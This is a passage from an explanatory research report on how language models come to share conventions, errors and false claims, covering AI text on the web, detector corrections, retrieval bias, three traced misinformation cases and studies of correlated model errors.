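Each model's groups favoured certain letters, whereas interchangeable letters should have won equally often. Some of this bias came from preferences already visible in a single copy. When the whole alphabet was available, individual copies overwhelmingly chose A on their first turn, and groups always settled on A.

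When the only options were Q and M, however, single copies showed no clear preference. Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 first turns, close enough to half to be chance. Groups of copies still favoured M, and the researchers traced the start of this bias to the third game.

The table shows two histories in which a copy had twice failed to match its partner. The second is the same as the first, but with Q and M swapped.

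| First game | Second game | Chance of choosing Q next | Chance of choosing M next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Played Q, partner played M | Played M, partner played Q | 45% | 55% |
| Played M, partner played Q | Played Q, partner played M | 15% | 85% |

If the model treated the letters alike, swapping them in the history would swap their probabilities, and the chance of choosing M after the second history would be 45% instead of 85%. Averaged over the eight most likely histories of two games, the chance of choosing M was 56%. Copies that had played more games then passed this preference for M on to copies that had played fewer.

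This resembles the shared prior in the work of Griffiths and Kalish, because groups with no contact can end up favouring the same answer. But testing a single copy with no history would not reveal the preference. For example, a developer could find that a model is equally likely to give either year for the footbridge, yet see groups of copies settle on one year far more often than the other.

#### How a minority overturns a convention

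Once a group had settled on a letter, it normally kept that letter indefinitely. *The emergence of consensus* (Baronchelli, 2018) explains that most models of social agreement have this property, although agreement among people is often fragile. A small group of people who refuse to change can sometimes move everyone else to a new convention.

Ashery and colleagues tested this by adding copies that always played the other letter. The share needed to change the convention depended on the model and on the letter. In groups of Llama 3 copies, 2% was enough in one case, or one copy in a group of 48. With Llama 2, it took as many as 67%. Groups of Llama 3.1 copies that started with the less favoured letter switched to the favoured one without any added copies.

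A simplified rule shows why there is a threshold. Suppose every ordinary player chooses the letter that most of its last five partners used, and a fraction c of the group always plays the new letter. If x is the new letter's share of all choices, a large group settles where

x = c + (1 − c) × [10x³(1 − x)² + 5x⁴(1 − x) + x⁵]

The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least three of five partners used the new letter. If 15% of players are committed, the new letter levels off at about 20% of choices. If 20% are committed, each ordinary player who switches makes others more likely to switch, and the whole group ends up using the new letter. The threshold is about 17% committed players, but it would be 50% if players who switched did not influence anyone else.

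The range is much wider in the experiment because the models treat the letters unequally, which the rule doesn't account for. DeGroot's averaging model has no such threshold, since a single person who never changes their opinion can move the whole group.

### From names to facts

When a model answers a factual question, it can rely on knowledge from training as well as its partners' answers. That knowledge can anchor the model much as real data anchors a retrained one. A group of models would probably settle less easily on a wrong year for the moon landing than on the letter M. *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* reports that in earlier studies, AI agents tended to reject false claims, often because of safety filters.

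Dating an obscure footbridge is more like the case of the letters, because the models may know nothing that favours one year. If an operator also rewards them for giving matching answers, a wrong year could become as stable as a convention. Deleting the records of past answers would end the agreement, although a new group of the same models might well settle on the same year again.

The simplified rule also suggests how many models would need to check a source to correct such an error. Suppose a large group has settled on 1912, but some models always consult the council minutes and answer 1932. The others give whichever year most of their last five partners gave. If 10% of the models check, 1932 stays at about 11% of answers, because the others rarely have enough checkers among their last five partners. If 20% check, the whole group eventually switches to 1932. But if 20% of the models had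 copied 1912 from the same faulty guide and always repeated it, they could just as easily move a group from the correct year to the wrong one.

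## AI text on the web and false claims that several models repeat

The loop can run outside the laboratory only if models' output makes up a noticeable part of the web pages that developers and search tools collect, and if false claims persist as they pass from one model to another.

### How much of the web is AI text

In July 2026, about 10% of English-language web pages showed signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) reported this figure in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study for the US-based Pew Research Center. They drew 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots, going back to January 2021. Open Pangram, a freely available detector, scored each page from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and the researchers counted pages that scored at least 0.2 as showing signs of AI use.

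Many of these pages are older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Among the July 2026 pages with a later publication date, 35% showed signs of AI. But the Pew Research Center found a date on only 10% to 15% of pages, and dated pages may differ from the rest. Pew also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's commercial detector, which agreed with the open one 96% of the time. Much of this agreement could come from chance, because two detectors that each flagged 5% of pages at random would agree on about 90%.

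In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled English-language websites by the date the Internet Archive, a digital library, first saved them. By mid-2025, Pangram's commercial detector classified about 35% of new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

The largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. It estimates that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, a higher share than Pew's estimate, and that the share had been rising by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. For English pages alone, its estimate is 32.8%, more than three times Pew's, although both studies used the same archive and main detector.

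#### Correcting for detector errors

Part of the gap comes from the treatment of errors. A detector's sensitivity is the fraction of AI text that it catches, and its false positive rate is the fraction of human text that it wrongly flags. If both are known, then

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Pew reported that its detector flagged 10% of pages, but didn't correct that share for the detector's errors. According to Visokay and colleagues, Open Pangram detects about 72.5% of fully AI-generated English text. Pew's detector also flagged roughly 1% of pages from before ChatGPT existed. Using these figures as the detection rate and the false positive rate raises Pew's 10% to 12.6%.

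The two teams also counted different pages. Visokay and colleagues excluded failed captures and pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which together made up 42% of the archive. If the excluded pages contained no AI text, 12.6% of all pages would equal about 22% of the pages that remained. A stricter detector setting at Pew may explain the rest of the gap. The same detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022 in the larger study, and a detector set to flag fewer human-written pages usually misses more AI text.

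Visokay and colleagues had good reason to treat those early flags as errors. They ran Pangram's newest commercial detector on 20,100 pages from before 2022. The open detector had flagged 1,593 of these pages. The commercial detector flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593.

Their estimate for pages with no English, 17.0%, is less reliable. In their tests, Open Pangram caught only 36% of AI text in other languages, so the correction nearly triples the share that remains after removing false positives. More than half of the non-English pages were in languages they had no test data for.

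#### AI-written and AI-assisted text

*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) counted websites where a model wrote most or all of the prose. It ran Binoculars, a detector based on how predictable a text is, on 15 pages from each site and combined the scores, which was much more reliable than using a single page. The method mislabelled 0.12% of test sites written by people, and it rarely counted sites where a model had polished human-written text.

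| Work | What the researchers counted | What qualified as AI text | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | Written or substantially edited by AI | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages with enough text, August 2026 | Generated or edited by AI | 24% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, mid-2025 | Generated or assisted by AI | 35% |
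| He and Govindan | English websites with enough prose, January to July 2026 | Most or all of the site's prose | 20.9% |

*Future of AI Models* (Satharasi and Iyengar, 2025) cites a much higher figure from a study by the marketing software company Ahrefs, which found AI-generated material in 74.2% of new pages. That figure can include pages with only one generated paragraph.

None of these figures measures the share of claims that lack outside support. Detectors respond to a text's style, which is weak evidence of where its facts came from. A detector might flag the local historian's page if she used a chatbot to tidy up her account of the council minutes, even though the year she gives, 1932, is grounded. It would pass a blogger's page as human if he read 1912 in a chatbot's answer and retold it in his own words.

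The share of pages with AI text also varies widely around the average. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by how many other important domains link to them. In August 2026, AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most central group and 27.5% in the least central, which consists mostly of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. It appeared on about 6% of government and university pages. An obscure local subject such as the footbridge is more likely to appear on the kinds of pages where AI text is most common, and fewer pages mention it in total, so there are fewer to outweigh a mistake.

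#### More similar, but not measurably less accurate

Dolezal and colleagues counted new websites and also compared their content. Sites with AI text were more similar to each other in meaning than other sites were, with an average cosine similarity of 0.070 compared with 0.053. Both numbers are low because random websites have little in common.

To measure accuracy, the researchers had a model extract up to five factual claims from each site and asked 50 people to check claims against established sources. Months with more AI text did not have a significantly higher share of refuted claims. But with only about 33 months of data, a correlation must exceed roughly 0.34 to be significant, so the test could easily miss a modest effect. The test also could not distinguish a hundred sites that repeated the same wrong year from a hundred that each gave a different wrong year.

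Similarity can also rise for other reasons. Satharasi and Iyengar measured similarity in English Wikipedia articles from 2013 to 2025 and found a steady increase that began years before chatbots were widely used. They suggest that earlier translation software may have contributed, but changes in the sample could have too.

### From web pages to training data

If 24% of web pages contain AI text, the synthetic share of a training set could be much lower or much higher. Developers discard most of what they collect, buy or license other text, and add synthetic data. Suppose a training set is 70% web text, 15% licensed books and articles, and 15% text that the developer generated. If 24% of the web text is synthetic, the total is about 32%. If filters halve the synthetic share of the web text, the total is still about 23%.

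The usual filters don't seem designed to do that. He and Govindan selected pages with the quality rules of Dolma, a public training dataset. These rules reject pages with heavy repetition, few ordinary words or too many bullet points. They also dropped short pages and pages that mostly duplicated others on the same site, and kept only about a fifth of the original pages. The 20.9% of sites that were mostly machine-written had passed all these checks. Fluent generated prose is the kind of text such rules are meant to keep.

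Removing duplicates does little against a claim that models have reworded, and some developers now reword text deliberately. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) studies how to turn web pages into tutorials and other structured formats for training. One configuration produced over 10.5 million documents. An audit found that only 0.057% of them shared a ten-word sequence with the tests used to evaluate models, but this figure doesn't measure whether their facts were right. If the original page gave 1912 for the footbridge, a faithful tutorial would repeat that date.

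Some developers of open models publish what they add to their training data. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which presents a family of Portuguese language models, describes a synthetic dataset made to fill gaps where web text is scarce or poor. The developers started from 15 existing collections, including Wikipedia and the model-generated Cosmopedia-v2, so synthetic text helped produce more synthetic text for training. If the new dataset contained an error, there would be little good web text on the subject to contradict it.

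Outsiders can't make the same check on the leading companies' models. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searched public training data for reworded copies of test questions. It concluded that closed datasets probably contain more, because developers often create such rewordings on purpose. Nobody outside those companies can say what share of their data is synthetic, or how many pages about a given subject come from one source.

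### Filtering out AI text with a detector

A developer could run a detector over the collected pages and discard those it flags. For English, Visokay and colleagues report a sensitivity of 72.5% and a false positive rate of 4.5%. Out of 1,000 pages, 328 contain AI text. At those rates, the detector misses about 90 of these and keeps about 642 of the 672 human pages, so the synthetic share falls from 33% to 12%. In other languages, the same detector catches little more than a third of AI text, so most of it would remain.

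How well the detector works on a single claim depends on luck. If the three pages that date the footbridge to 1912 were all AI-written and the detector's misses were independent, the detector would remove all three only 38% of the time. It might also remove the historian's page if she had used a chatbot to edit it.

Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, tested a softer method in a retraining loop. Instead of deleting pages, they sampled each text with a weight that fell as the detector's estimate of AI authorship rose:

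weight ∝ (1 − q)ᵇ

Here q is the estimated probability that a model wrote the text, and b, which is at least 1, controls how strongly the method favours text that looks human. They drew one and a half times as many samples as the pool contained, with at most ten copies of any text.

The detector was about 95% accurate on the kinds of text it was trained on. Its accuracy fell to 86% on unfamiliar subjects and text from GPT-4, which it had not seen in training. Stowe and Patil compared 15 existing detectors in *Spotlights and Blindspots* and found that none did best in every area.

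Even so, the weighting kept the models stable when Drayson and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and SmolLM2, two small language models, for ten generations on mixtures of Wikipedia articles and the models' own output. Without the detector, the models gradually became worse at predicting real text. Final perplexity was between 1.5% and 7.4% lower with the detector than without it in 11 of the 12 conditions, and 26% lower in the other. When half of the pool was human text, the models did slightly better than models trained on the human text alone, so some of the synthetic text was useful.

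The experiment's conditions were favourable, since human text always made up at least a third of the pool, the models had at most 360 million parameters, and the synthetic text came from the models under study. A web crawl contains output from many models, including new ones that no detector has been trained to recognise. The experiment measured how well models predict Wikipedia prose, so it is evidence that detection can protect general quality, but it did not test whether filtering stops a specific false claim.

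### Do search tools favour AI text?

AI text can also reach a model through search, where its rank matters more than its share of the web. In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (2024), Dai and colleagues had language models rewrite human passages without changing their meaning. Neural search programs tended to rank the rewritten versions higher, and since the meaning was the same, the difference in rank must have come from the wording.

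Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, simulated what happens as generated pages accumulate. For each of 1,000 questions, they collected ten pages from Google and then added 20 synthetic articles one at a time. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote each article by combining some of the Google pages, with instructions to optimise it for search engines. They ranked the pages either with BM25, a standard formula based on the words a page shares with the query, or with GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-nano then answered the question from the top ten pages.

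| Synthetic share of all pages | Synthetic share of top ten, BM25 | Synthetic share of top ten, language model | Correct answers, BM25 | Correct answers, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 42.9% | 45.1% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68.1% | 76.0% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

Synthetic pages took more than their share of the top places, but the researchers had designed them to rank well. So this study, unlike the one by Dai and colleagues, can't separate a preference for AI text from the effect of optimisation.

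Accuracy hardly changed because about 67% of the synthetic articles contained the correct answer, compared with 52% of the Google pages. The synthetic articles probably did better because each combined several originals. But all 20 articles on a question drew on the same ten pages, so their agreement adds little evidence, and measuring accuracy would not reveal this.

Yu and colleagues also tested deliberately misleading articles. Once these made up at least half of the pool, they took 19% to 24% of the top places in BM25's rankings, but less than 0.1% in the language model's. The model that wrote the answers almost never cited them, and accuracy with BM25 fell by less than three percentage points. These results are reassuring only about crude misinformation, because the articles began as clickbait and drew on none of the original pages. A competent town guide with one wrong year would look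 more like the articles that ranked well.

#### When a model finds its own articles

A model may give even more weight to text that it wrote itself. Druck and Smith (2026) simulated this in *RAG Collapse*, a study for the marketing firm Graphite, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. "RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering with the help of a search tool. A model answered a question from real web pages, then expanded one or more of its answers into online articles. The articles replaced some or all of the original pages, or joined them in a searchable pool, and the model answered again.

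In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. GPT-5.2's ten answers to a question about the best Twitch streamers (people who broadcast live video) at first included different names. By the fifth round, every name appeared either in all ten answers or in none. Nine repetitions of the simulation ended with different sets of names, so the outcome depended partly on chance, much as it does under drift.

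A single self-written article was sometimes enough to start the process. Druck and Smith controlled for quality and still found that models cited their own articles more often than the original pages. A control without self-written articles did not collapse.

The simulations differed from the real web in two important ways. No new human pages appeared during a run, and two of the three designs guaranteed that the search would return the model's own articles. The researchers also excluded questions with one correct answer, so the results concern the variety of answers rather than their truth. Since each model read only its own articles, two models could settle on different lists.

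There is less evidence from working search engines. He and Govindan sent Bing 10,000 how-to questions in 2025 and found that 13.6% of the sites they could classify were mostly machine-written. At least one such site appeared in the top 20 results for about two-thirds of the questions. The 13.6% share is lower than the 20.9% they found in Common Crawl, but the crawl data are from 2026 and cover all subjects, so the comparison doesn't show whether Bing favours or avoids machine-written sites.

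### Three false claims traced to their source

Simulations and surveys of web pages show that errors can spread between models through AI text on the web. To find out whether a particular error spread this way, researchers have to identify its origin and rule out the simpler explanation that several models copied the same human source.

#### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Vegetative electron microscopy does not exist, but the phrase has appeared in about two dozen scientific papers. In 2025, Aaron Snoswell, Kevin Witzenberger and Rayane El Masri traced it in an article for The Conversation, *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*. It apparently arose when software digitising two papers from the 1950s joined "vegetative" in one column of text to "electron microscopy" in the next. Decades later, the phrase turned up in papers by Iranian scientists, possibly through a translation error.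 Scanning electron microscopy is a real technique, and the Persian words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

The researchers tested which models had learned the phrase by giving them passages from the old papers to complete. GPT-3 often produced the phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, from competing companies, still produced it. The models did not need a search tool to produce the phrase, so it must have come from their training data, and the researchers considered Common Crawl the most likely source.

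Here, many models copied a scanning error, perhaps reinforced by a human translation error, rather than picking it up through a recursive loop. A loop might have started if scientists took the phrase from an AI writing tool and published it, but nobody has shown this for a particular paper. The test was also hard on the models, because it asked them to complete a passage from a paper that contains the error. Repeating the phrase there shows that a model has absorbed it, but not that the model would recommend the technique to a student.

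Correction has worked poorly. One journal retracted a paper containing the phrase and another publisher corrected one, but neither step changes a model that has already learned it. A developer who wanted to remove the phrase from future models would have to know it was an error and then find it among billions of pages.

#### An invented eye condition

In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, worked with colleagues to invent an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. They posted two fake papers about it under a fictional author's name. The papers contained obvious jokes, including thanks to the Starfleet Academy from *Star Trek*.

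*Nature* reported in April 2026 that several chatbots, including Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, Perplexity and ChatGPT, described the condition as real within weeks of its first appearance online. This speed suggests that they retrieved the claim from the web, since retraining usually takes longer.

Four products repeated the false claim that a made-up disease was real. The claim came from one human hoax, so the products could all repeat it without using each other's output. People also spread the claim further when a journal article cited one of the fake papers as genuine research. The journal later retracted the article.

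In principle, such a claim is easier to correct when a model retrieves it than when the model learned it in training, because a search can return the debunking along with the hoax. By 2026 some answers had become sceptical, but not consistently. The answer depends on which pages the search finds and on whether the model gives more weight to the debunking than to something that looks like a medical paper.

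#### An encyclopedia written by a model

The closest known case to the footbridge example involves Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. xAI's model, Grok, generates the articles. In January 2026, *The Guardian* reported that ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, had cited Grokipedia nine times in answers to just over a dozen test questions. In one answer, ChatGPT repeated details that the newspaper had already shown to be false about the historian Richard Evans and his work as an expert witness in a libel trial.

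Here one company's model wrote a page, and another company's model found it through search and passed on its contents. A correction had been published, but the false details were still in the encyclopedia, which the search tool evidently treated as a usable source.

Even this case establishes only one link in an interaction graph, from Grok to ChatGPT. Grok may have taken the details from a human-written page instead of inventing them. *The Guardian* found that Anthropic's Claude also cited Grokipedia, but on other subjects, so the report does not show several models repeating the same error. There is also no evidence that ChatGPT's answer influenced another model.

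The reporters could trace how the details reached ChatGPT because it cited its source. If ChatGPT had learned the details in training instead, the reporters would have needed access to the training data and a record of when each page appeared.

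## How alike deployed models are and what explains it

Tracing one false claim at a time is slow, so several research teams have asked models from competing developers the same questions and counted how often the answers match. Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply by being right, so the teams then have to work out how much of the agreement has another cause.

### Agreement beyond accuracy

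Suppose two models each answer 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions and get 800 right. The table compares an invented result with what we would expect if the models made mistakes independently and spread them evenly over the wrong options.

| | Independent errors | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 700 |
| Only one right | 320 | 200 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 27 | 40 |
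| Both wrong, same answer | 13 | 60 |

Independent models would agree on 65.3% of the questions, and this pair agrees on 76%. To adjust for accuracy, we divide the excess agreement by the largest excess possible:

(observed − expected)/(1 − expected) = (0.760 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.31

The score is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree. Without the adjustment, two independent models with 95% accuracy would look more alike than this pair, because they would agree on 90% of the questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to the probabilities the models give each option, so that two nearly undecided models don't count as complete opposites.

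A simpler measure is how often both models give the same wrong answer on the questions they both get wrong. For the invented pair, this is 60%, compared with 33% if their errors were independent.

Shared wrong answers are better evidence of a common source than shared right ones. The source may be one model's output or a human-written page that both models learned from. For example, if models answer a four-option question correctly 80% of the time and spread their errors evenly, an independent model has a 6.7% chance of giving any particular wrong answer. Two models that took their answer from a common source would always match. A shared right answer therefore raises the odds of a common source by a factor of only 1.25 (1/0.8), while a shared wrong answer raises them by a factor of 15. If four-fifths of wrong answers go to one tempting option, sharing that option raises the odds by a factor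 of about 6.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for tempting wrong answers by checking how often other models choose them. This makes comparisons between pairs of models fairer. But if every model had learned the same wrong opening year for a footbridge, such as 1912, the correction would treat that year as a tempting answer and discount some of the models' agreement.

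### Shared mistakes on tests

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed published answers from two leaderboards. On Helm, which covered 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%.

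Models from the same company shared more errors, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM after adjusting for other factors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with their adjusted measure. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups. When models graded other models' written answers, they also gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A developer who uses one model to filter another's output may therefore keep the errors that both models make.

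Newer models still get some of the same questions wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models from 21 families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a smaller pool of 15 leading models, all 15 were wrong on 16 of 480 questions from a mixed set and 6 of 200 from a harder set. Both rates, about 3%, were far higher than the correlations between pairs of models predicted, and the gap remained when the pool had only one model per provider. The estimate depends on 22 questions, and the models may have given different wrong answers.

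*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It compares these with the correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research, using other questions, typically found among people. The comparison may exaggerate the difference between models and people. If error means forecast minus outcome, a surprising outcome shifts everyone's error in the same direction, which makes the errors correlate. Two people who independently chose 40% or 60% at random for each of many coin tosses would have an error correlation of about 0.96.

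### Similar answers to open-ended requests

Accuracy can't explain why models respond alike to the many requests that have no single correct answer. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three creativity tests to 102 people and 22 models. Their main comparison used seven of the models, each from a different developer. They converted the answers to embeddings and measured the average distance between respondents, where a greater distance means more variety.

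| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Think of unusual uses for everyday objects | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Write a chain of associated words | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| List ten unrelated words | 0.82 | 0.67 |

The models scored about as well as people on individual originality, so an inventive answer from one model can still resemble the answers of the others. Wenger and Kenett removed differences in style by using only one-word answers to the first task, which narrowed the gap between people and models but did not close it (0.85 against 0.71). Telling the models to give bold and original ideas raised their variety on that task from 0.46 to 0.58. Five Llama models were about as varied as the seven unrelated ones, which suggests that a shared developer added little to the similarity.

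In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested over 70 models on 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations, and reported detailed results for 25 of them. Each model answered every request 50 times. The average cosine similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests usually scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Some models even shared wording, as when DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in describing a collection of phone cases.

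Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that answers to unrelated requests are a poor baseline, because any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and vocabulary. They compared pairs of the original study's answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was already 0.70 to 0.72, close to the lower end of the range Jiang and colleagues reported for different models.

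Some excess similarity remained. Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of pairs of answers from the same model scored above 0.8 for similarity, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, compared with 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas. This is more direct evidence that single models repeat themselves than that different models converge.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) uses a score that also depends on the choice of baseline. The score is 1 if answers from different models are as similar as answers from one model, and 0 if they are only as similar as random pairs. For example, if similarity is 0.80 within models and 0.76 between them, the score is 0.94 when the random pairs come from unrelated requests and have a similarity of 0.11. The score drops to 0.56 when the random pairs are different ideas in response to the same request and have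 a similarity of 0.71.

Counting ideas avoids this problem. Forty-three of the original models wrote 2,150 metaphors about time, and 90% of these compared time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 81% of the answers used a river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

People also compare time to a river, so the concentration might accurately reflect human habits. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of them. They did find that telling the models to avoid the obvious reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, averaged over the 12 topics. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports that such prompts made individual ideas more novel, but that models from different providers still produced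 overlapping ideas, many of them about digital technology.

### Six possible causes

Jiang and colleagues did not determine why the models are alike, but mentioned shared data sources and contamination by synthetic text among the possibilities. The main candidate causes would produce different patterns of similarity.

| Cause | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Overlapping human text | The same errors in older human writing and in models trained before AI text was common |
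| Similar architectures | Different errors from a model with another design, even after training on the same data |
| Similar preference training | A rise in similarity when developers train models on people's preferences |
| Distillation from the same teacher | Clusters of models that reproduce one model's peculiar mistakes |
| Flawed test questions | Shared "errors" on particular questions that vanish after someone corrects the test |
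| Recursive contamination | Shared claims that first appeared in model output, and more of them as AI text accumulates |

In distillation, developers deliberately train a model on another model's output to pass on that model's abilities. Recursive contamination happens when they collect AI text from the web without selecting it for that purpose. Both processes train models on model output, and both can produce synthetic consensus.

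#### Human text, preferences and architecture

Developers train their models on overlapping human text. Vu and colleagues found that GPT, Llama and PaLM all learned from Wikipedia and collections of books, as well as Common Crawl. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four families of models about 300 writing systems and found that the models erred in almost the same directions, which it attributes to their shared web data. But web data can also contain other models' output, so this result doesn't show whether the similar errors come from shared human text or from training on model output.

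*Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) found that different models' ratings of emotions had a correlation of 0.72 with each other but only 0.47 with people's ratings. If the models were just reproducing a common human view, the two correlations should be about equal, so the models share some influence that the surveyed people don't. That influence could still be human text, since the people who write most of the web may differ from those who answer surveys.

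Preference training may explain some of the similarity between models because developers reward similar qualities, such as politeness and clarity. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) compared successive training stages of two open model families, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Each model's answers to the same request were already very similar after the first stage of fine-tuning, which used example instructions and answers. Later training on preferences and on checkable answers made them only slightly more similar.

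Fortier and colleagues also tested three models that had only been pretrained. They asked each model for metaphors and started its reply with "Sure! Happy to help." All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. But Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of answers, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. Pretraining can evidently make each model repetitive, but the models don't always repeat the same thing. The experiment used only five topics. How often a comparison appeared in the training text did not by itself predict which one a model would favour.

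These results do not rule out a role for later training. Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, and this trend was clearest among models fine-tuned to follow instructions. In experiments by Kong and colleagues, loosening safety training did not reliably widen the range of conversations, but those experiments tested the narrowness of conversation rather than the similarity of errors across developers.

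Architecture seems to explain part of the similarity. On Hugging Face, models with the same base architecture shared 7.6 percentage points more of their errors after adjusting for other factors. This difference is small compared with how much more often models share errors overall than they would by guessing, and models with the same architecture may also share other features. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggested that using Mamba, which has a different design from most language models, may not be enough to make errors more varied.

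*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) found a larger contrast when models labelled texts for researchers. RoBERTa, an older model that reads a whole passage at once, shared fewer errors with models that generate text one token at a time. On two tasks, both kinds of model missed 24% and 27% of the questions that at least one missed. But RoBERTa also relied more on the researchers' own training examples, so architecture may not be the reason.

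#### Distillation and an almost identical pair

Kim and colleagues found one pair of models that looks much like a case of copying or common origin. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. One company might have trained its model on the other's output, or the two products might have run on nearly the same model, but it's impossible to tell which from the answers alone.

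Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, which rules out distillation within a company as an explanation for similarity, but not distillation between companies. If many developers had trained their models on the output of one widely used model, its answers should be unusually close to those of their models. Jiang and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen models tended to be more similar than others to models outside their families. This fits distillation, but a model that gives especially typical answers would also be close to many others, even if none of them had been trained on its output.

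#### Flawed questions

A wrong answer key can make accurate models appear to share errors. Suppose 3% of the four-option questions on a test have the wrong answer marked as correct, and models otherwise err independently. Two models that each know 60% of the true answers would give the same answer on 36% of the questions marked wrong for both, barely above the 33% expected with a correct key. For two models that each know 90% of the true answers, the figure would be 73%, because both actually answered most of those questions correctly.

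Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models share more errors. Flawed answer keys could therefore explain some of this pattern, as could questions that invite a common misunderstanding. Goel and colleagues found only slightly greater similarity on harder questions, but a question can be misleading without being hard. Flawed keys are less likely to explain the errors that weak models share, and every pair of models on Hugging Face shared more wrong answers than guessing would produce. Flawed keys also can't explain similar answers to creative tasks, which have no key.

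The few questions that all 15 leading models missed are an obvious place to look for mistakes in the answer key. If an expert found that the key was wrong and the models were right, what looks like a shared error would be agreement on the correct answer.

The order of the options can also make models look more alike than they are, because two models that both choose B when guessing will share wrong answers regardless of what option B contains. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that, apart from differences in overall skill, the strongest pattern in the errors of 24 models was a preference for certain answer letters. When he rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter instead of the content. The pattern depended mostly on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

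#### Can anyone see the effect of recursion?

Controlled experiments show that models can become more similar when they train on each other's output, and the web text developers now collect contains a substantial amount of AI writing. It is therefore plausible that such training contributes to the similarity of deployed models, but none of the comparisons here isolates its effect, because none includes otherwise identical models trained with and without other models' output.

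Newer models learn from more AI text, but they also learn from more human text and are often larger and more accurate, so comparing them with older models does not isolate the effect of the AI text. RoBERTa's unusual errors fit the prediction that a 2019 model should agree less with recent ones, but its different design and training could also explain them. A newer model can also pick up an error without recursion, as GPT-3 did with "vegetative electron microscopy" before ChatGPT existed.

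Training data alone can also be hard to interpret. Fortier and colleagues tried to teach Llama 3.1 new metaphors by adding them to a fine-tuning set of about a thousand examples. One copy was enough to strengthen a plausible comparison, while an implausible one, such as time as a sandwich, needed five to seven. If the same is true of facts, a model might learn a believable wrong year for a footbridge from a few pages, which would be difficult to find in the training data.

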